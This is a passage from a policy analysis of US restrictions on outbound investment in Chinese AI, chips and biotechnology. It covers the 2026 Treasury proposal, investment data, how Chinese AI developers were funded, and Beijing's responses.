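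The Act covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that Congress also included Venezuela, but only for as long as it remained under Nicolás Maduro's regime. The Treasury left Venezuela out of its 2026 proposal. Congress also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) to the original three sectors. The 2024 rule already banned investment in makers of the most powerful supercomputers, but it treated supercomputers as part of the chip sector. The Treasury can add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and asking for public comment.

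Congress also granted investors several requests that the Treasury had rejected in 2024. The law firm O'Melveny lists an exception for deals below a size the Treasury will set, and another for banks that underwrite a company's initial public offering. The Treasury may publish a database of covered companies, which need not be complete, and may give investors confidential, non-binding advice on a deal before they sign. But Americans who direct a foreign company's notifiable deals will have to report them.

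The Treasury has 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to write the new regulations, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The 2024 rule stays in force until then. The Treasury has told investors to keep complying with it in full, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

### The 2026 proposal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent released the draft replacement on October 22, 2026. It would ban nearly all new private American investment in Chinese AI developers. Wiley's lawyers called its changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest", but WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the draft more accurately.

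| Subject | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI | Banned, notifiable or unrestricted, depending on the system's use and training compute | Banned for any AI system |
| Biotechnology | Covered only where it involves AI | Banned for a long list of activities |
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Ties to China | Place of organisation, headquarters or management, or at least 50 percent Chinese ownership | Adds control by a Chinese person through any means, and the place where the company does most of its business |
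| Blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a banned one | The Entity List and certain others | Adds the Pentagon's 1260H list and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies |
| Americans who work for foreign companies | May not direct banned deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they direct |

The draft calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but its definition covers far more than very advanced systems. Rhodium Group reads it as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The draft would bar investment in DeepSeek and in the Shenzhen warehouse-robot start-up. Amidi's fund could not have invested in Noematrix, because Amidi would have had to block the investment.

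Rhodium Group says the compute thresholds were dropped because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Trump had also removed one of the original reasons for using compute when he revoked Biden's AI order.

These are good reasons to abandon the old thresholds, but they don't explain why the Treasury chose to ban everything. Congress let it set the technical parameters for AI, so it could have kept the ban for some systems and required notices for the rest. A flat ban does spare investors from finding out how much compute a secretive Chinese developer used. But the rule would treat a company with a tiny model for sorting parcels like one that builds China's most capable systems. The Treasury would also lose information, because investors don't file notices about deals they aren't allowed to make.

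The wider test of Chinese control looks like a response to Manus. A company would be covered if a Chinese person could direct its management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise", and officials could look past its formal headquarters to where it does its work. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to prevent a repeat of the Manus dispute, and expects the test to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands. Both of the arguments from Benchmark's lawyers would have been much harder to make under the proposal, since its definition of AI includes agent software.

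The Treasury added biotechnology on its own initiative. According to WilmerHale, the draft would ban investment in companies that use biological systems to produce medicines, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or dangerous toxins, and in makers of brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing equipment. Wiley reports that the Treasury cited biological weapons, the security of American supply chains and the risk that rival countries will learn to make their own technology with military and surveillance uses. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notices, so that officials could learn about the risks before banning anything. Instead, the Treasury proposed bans, mostly without technical limits on what they cover. The draft would treat a company developing an ordinary cancer drug the same as one working on toxins, which seems hard to justify.

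The 1260H list, named after a section of the 2021 defence act, is the Pentagon's list of what it considers Chinese military companies. The draft would bar an otherwise notifiable deal if the target or one of its affiliates were on the list. This would change nothing for AI developers, because the draft already bans investment in all of them. It matters more for chips, because deals involving older and less sensitive products would remain notifiable, although the draft adds high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and other items to the bans.

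### The small-deal floor, and what investors object to

Accounts differ on whether the draft's $50,000 floor applies to bans as well as notices. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported for the Associated Press that the rule would apply only to investments above that amount, which implies that someone could legally put $40,000 into a Chinese AI lab under the rule. The COINS Act makes this reading plausible because it excludes small deals from the rules altogether. But it lets the Treasury define those deals, and the Treasury might have drawn the exception more narrowly for banned technologies, so an investor would be unwise to rely on a news summary. The floor is low either way, and Amidi's fund would have been above it.

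The main complaints so far concern cost and competition. Jason Chipman, a WilmerHale partner, told Wiseman and Tang that investors would need "more substantial compliance programs". Rhodium Group describes a worry that foreign companies will see American executives as liabilities. Under the proposal, an American at a European fund would have to report any notifiable deal he knowingly directed, even if his employer had no other connection to the United States. Drug companies similarly complain that European firms could keep investing in Chinese biotechnology after their American competitors had to stop.

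Supporters want the restrictions to be broad. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told the same reporters that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Yet the Treasury would let Americans buy listed Chinese shares, although Trump suggested in 2025 that it might restrict them. An American could therefore buy shares in a listed Chinese AI company but not a small private stake in a start-up, even if its model was a thousand times smaller.

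The compute thresholds remain law for now. The Treasury is accepting comments on the draft until December 7, 2026, and may change it before issuing a final rule. The new rule would not be retroactive, but the Treasury proposes to keep applying the 2024 rule to deals made while it was in force, so investors who failed to report such a deal could still face a fine.

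## Did it deny China capital and know-how?

American venture investment in China collapsed before Biden signed the order. It peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018 and fell to an estimated total of less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Rhodium Group figures reported by the South China Morning Post. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* puts it at $1.3 billion in 2022, the year before the order. That was the lowest in ten years and more than 90 percent below the peak. The order can't be the main reason for this decline, especially since the rule took effect only in 2025. It may still have kept American money from returning during the AI boom, and Chinese developers may have suffered for it, but those claims need separate evidence.

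### How far American investment fell

No public dataset seems to track American investment in Chinese AI year by year. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) adds up funding rounds that included an American venture firm, but for Chinese companies of every kind. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, Tng and George (2026) use figures from their employer, the data company PitchBook, on venture investment in Chinese AI from all countries.

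| Year | American venture investment in China, Rhodium Group ($ billion) | Rounds with an American venture investor, S&P Global ($ billion) | All venture investment in Chinese AI, Tng and George ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.4 | – | 17.9 |
| 2019 | under 4 (estimate) | – | 10.6 |
| 2020 | – | – | 16.5 |
| 2021 | – | – | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 1.3 | 8.26 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | – | 3.93 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | – | – | 11.0 |
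| 2025 | – | – | 10.5 |
| 2026, to April 12 | – | – | 9.1 |

S&P's figure for 2022 is six times Rhodium's, presumably because it includes other investors' contributions to the same rounds. The number of rounds also fell, from 216 in 2022 to 116 in 2023, so lower valuations don't fully explain the decline in investment. Other foreign investors were leaving too. South China Morning Post's *US dollars exit China’s VC market* puts all foreign venture capital in China at $3.7 billion in 2023, a tenth of its 2021 peak.

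The best figure for American investment in later years is its share of Chinese start-up funding. Dealroom, another data company, found that this share fell from over 20 percent in 2017 and 2018 to under 2 percent by early 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. Chinese start-ups raised $6.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025, so an American share of under 2 percent would be less than $140 million.

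Foreign investors as a group kept investing in Chinese AI while the rule was in force. In PitchBook's data, deals with at least one foreign investor peaked at 9 to 10 percent of the money going into Chinese AI between 2018 and 2021, then fell to 3.7 percent in 2023. The share rose to 7.1 percent in 2025, the rule's first year, and to 21.6 percent in early 2026. A single deal could account for that last jump, since the smart-glasses maker Rokid raised $2 billion in January, about 22 percent of the year's total to mid-April. The foreign investors also need not be American.

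These shares are hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that deals with an American investor raised 37 percent of the money from 2015 to 2021. PitchBook may count the Chinese arms of American firms as domestic investors, which would affect the shares a lot because those arms were among the most active investors.

### Whether the order caused the fall

Beijing itself drove away many investors. Fortune (2025) lists investors' lingering unease over its 2021 and 2022 crackdown on technology companies among the causes of the venture slump, along with weak consumer spending and the new American restrictions. Investors also found it harder to cash out. Venture firms make money when a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, and Tng and George estimate that the value of such exits by Chinese AI companies fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023.

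Chinese investors also pulled back, which the US order doesn't explain. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reported that start-ups in China had raised only $26 billion by September 2024, more than 82 percent below the 2021 peak, and that funds investing in yuan shrank along with the foreign ones.

These shared troubles also don't explain why the American share fell from over 20 percent to under 2 percent. The trade war may be one reason Americans pulled out faster than other investors. Rhodium Group was already blaming it for part of the 2019 slump.

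Investors may also have pulled back because they anticipated the rule. American venture and private equity firms raised no new China-focused funds in 2022, according to Preqin data in The Wire China. By then the first Senate bill was a year old and Sullivan had twice mentioned investment limits in public. A venture fund typically runs for about ten years, so anyone raising one had to guess what the law would be a decade later.

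Sequoia and GGV, two of the biggest American venture firms in China, later split off their Asian businesses, in part because of the political tension. This looks like deterrence, but it also makes the data harder to interpret. When Sequoia's China arm became HSG, a database could start counting its investments as Chinese instead of American, even though the same people were still choosing the start-ups.

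No published study appears to have compared covered with uncovered sectors before and after the order. The closest, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), compares patenting in fields that American technology restrictions targeted with patenting in fields they didn't. In the targeted fields, American applications to China's patent office fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to the other fields, while applications from Chinese firms and from other countries showed no significant drop. This suggests that restrictions can make American companies in particular withdraw. But companies file patents in China largely because they plan to sell there, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors respond.

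Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, made a comparison of this type for one of Beijing's own laws and found that it cut venture investment sizeably. Someone could do the same for the order. The study would measure how American deals changed in covered fields (AI, chips and quantum computing) and in similar uncovered ones, such as batteries. It would then subtract the same difference for other foreign investors, to remove whatever happened to those fields for everybody:

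effect = (A covered − A uncovered) − (F covered − F uncovered)

Here A is the percentage change in American deals and F is the change in other foreigners' deals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American deals fell by 60 percent in covered fields and 40 percent elsewhere, while other foreigners' deals fell by 30 and 25 percent. The estimate would be −20 − (−5), or a loss of 15 percentage points that the general slump can't explain.

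Even this estimate would have problems. The "before" period would have to end by 2021, since investors saw the rule coming. If Gulf or European funds took over deals that Americans gave up, F would rise in the covered fields and the estimate would be too large. If Americans left China altogether because of the order, their deals in batteries would fall too, and the estimate would be too small.

In the existing data, AI held up better than the rest of the Chinese venture market. Its share of all Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 20.5 percent in 2024 and stayed near 20 percent in 2025. Worldwide enthusiasm for AI after ChatGPT could easily have hidden some harm from the order, but any harm was too small to reverse the rise in AI's share.

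### Who paid for China's AI models

DeepSeek grew with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* ranks High-Flyer among the top four Chinese funds that trade by algorithm. Asked about fundraising in a July 2024 interview, Liang replied, "Our challenge has never been money; it's the embargo on high-end chips" (translation from The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder*, 2025).

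Critics of the order could hardly ask for a better witness, though a hedge-fund billionaire isn't a typical founder. Liang also said something that suits the order's supporters. What China lacks, in his view, is confidence and the ability to organise talented people, and an experienced investor might help with both. (He added that domestic talent had built DeepSeek's V2 model.)

DeepSeek eventually took outside money. In May 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the government's main chip fund would lead the company's first round. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that when the round closed in June at more than $7 billion, Liang himself had put in the controlling share, and the top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

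DeepSeek held a second round within months. Tencent and CATL were again the largest investors, followed by the state-owned China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek reportedly sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion), at a valuation of $91.7 billion. None of the investors Yicai names is an American firm.

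Other developers also found backers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised $1 billion in February 2024 and another $700 million in January 2026. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a 2024 round for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Investors with links to the Chinese government took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Beijing has set up a guidance fund of about 1 trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion, for young technology companies, according to Digital Today (2026).

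Chinese AI firms still attract far less venture capital than American ones. By the OECD's count, they raised $13.9 billion in 2025, while American firms raised $194 billion. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) calls funding a major obstacle and notes that state funds prefer later-stage companies. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to Tng and George. If the American retreat hurt anyone, it was probably small, early-stage companies, because CSET found that most American deals were at that stage. We cannot judge the effect on start-ups that never got going from DeepSeek's success.

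Chinese AI start-ups have since found it easier to raise money. They raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to data from the Beijing firm Zero2IPO cited in OODA Loop's *China’s AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026). That is well above PitchBook's figure for a slightly longer period, so the two firms must define the market differently.

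Chinese models are close behind the American ones. China Money Network describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as approaching the best American systems in October 2026. It also reports that Chinese models handle over half of token traffic, up from 1.2 percent in 2024, presumably on a platform that lets developers choose among models. If chips are the real constraint, as Liang said, leaks in the export controls probably matter more than venture capital. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

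### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and its rival MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. They raised $559 million and $619 million, at valuations of about $6.6 billion each.

The rule's exception for public securities is awkward in Zhipu's case. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, so an American who bought a private stake after that would have made a prohibited investment. Once Zhipu's shares were trading, Americans could legally buy them as long as they got no special rights and the company wasn't on the older list of military-linked firms whose securities Americans can't buy.

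In guidance of December 23, 2025, the Treasury said that the exception for listed shares also covers new shares that a listed company sells later, if they are of the same class as those already trading. The company receives the money from these sales, whereas someone who buys existing shares pays another shareholder.

The guidance loosened other limits too, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, explain. A bank may briefly hold shares while it underwrites a company's stock market debut. An investor may have the right to nominate directors, if every shareholder with a stake that size has it, but not the right to appoint them. Zhipu listed 16 days later. (Nothing suggests that the Treasury had Zhipu in mind.)

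The most successful developers therefore end up in the gap in the rule, though by then they have usually had most of the coaching they will get. PitchBook's figures don't show how much of either company Americans bought.

### The arguments over effectiveness

Treasury Secretary Bessent says the 2026 proposal will stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Supporters have long argued that American investors' help matters more than their money, and history partly supports them. Navas and Gao (2023) wrote in *Examining US Investments in China* that dollar funds brought both capital and resources to China's young venture market. But China had few experienced investors of its own at the time, and it now has plenty, including some who learned the business at American firms.

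The rule doesn't stop Americans from meeting Chinese founders, either. Many American venture capitalists still spend weeks in China meeting them, according to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises*. One of the visiting firms was Founders Fund, even though its Delian Asparouhov had attacked Benchmark for backing Manus. Supporters of the rule can reply, probably correctly, that few visitors will work hard for a company they own no part of.

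Supporters also value the rule as a deterrent. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets". The splits at Sequoia and GGV suggest that investors respond to such signals, sometimes well before a rule exists. But the threat has few staff behind it. Egan and colleagues found that the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million of the $150 million Congress authorised, including for seven new employees. Fear of the rule may also deter investment in Chinese companies that Washington has no objection to.

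A third argument for the programme is that notices show the government where the money goes. About 100 notices give officials better information than the commercial databases they had before, though the proposed ban would leave few AI deals to report.

Representative Sherman's objection that China has its own money is strong for DeepSeek but weaker for an unknown start-up. The related claim that other foreign investors will replace American ones is harder to judge. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told a congressional commission that the United States was the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, so investors from other countries would have had a lot of American capital to replace. The rising foreign share in PitchBook's AI data is consistent with their having started to replace it.

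Americans have missed out on profits. Moonshot's valuation rose from $2.5 billion in February 2024 to $10 billion in January 2026. Navas and Gao described the old arrangement as good for both sides, and a Rhodium Group team led by Adam Lysenko had earlier urged Washington to avoid "unproductive decoupling without purpose". Supporters would say the gain in security justifies the lost returns, and it does if the policy denies China something.

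Other critics thought the 2024 rule too narrow. The House Select Committee on China pushed for the law that expanded it, according to Rhodium Group, and the Treasury now favors a much broader ban. Egan and colleagues expected the new law to have little effect on investment flows. They wrote before the October draft and wrongly assumed that the Treasury would stay close to the existing rule. They may still be right about the flows, because Americans supply under 2 percent of start-up funding, which leaves little investment to ban.

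### What allies and Beijing have done

No ally seems to have copied the American ban. The European Union has urged its members to review outbound investment in chips, AI and quantum computing, but the framework isn't mandatory, according to Caixin Global's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scrutinize Overseas Investment* (2026). Members were due to report by June 2026. Britain had no dedicated programme as of 2025, though ministers could use its National Security and Investment Act to review some purchases abroad. Taiwan and South Korea screened outbound investment before the United States did. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use its trade deals to press partners to adopt similar rules.

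Beijing has moved faster. According to Lazarus, its economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in late April 2026 not to accept American capital without clearance. She traces the instruction to Meta's purchase of Manus.

On July 1 a broader decree, Order No. 837, took effect. It lets the authorities review, restrict and unwind Chinese investors' deals abroad, and XBMA's *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) suggests it may be China's answer to the American programme. Under the order, a company may also need approval to send technical experts abroad or train foreigners there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A start-up would now find it much harder to follow Manus to Singapore.

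The government then turned to the models. In July it was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but Beijing would oversee transfers of the underlying technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

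Since April 2026, an American firm that wants a stake in Moonshot has had to satisfy both the US government, which worries that American investors bring know-how to China, and the Chinese government, which worries that foreign deals move know-how abroad. If the deal never happens, readers can't tell from investment figures which government stopped it.
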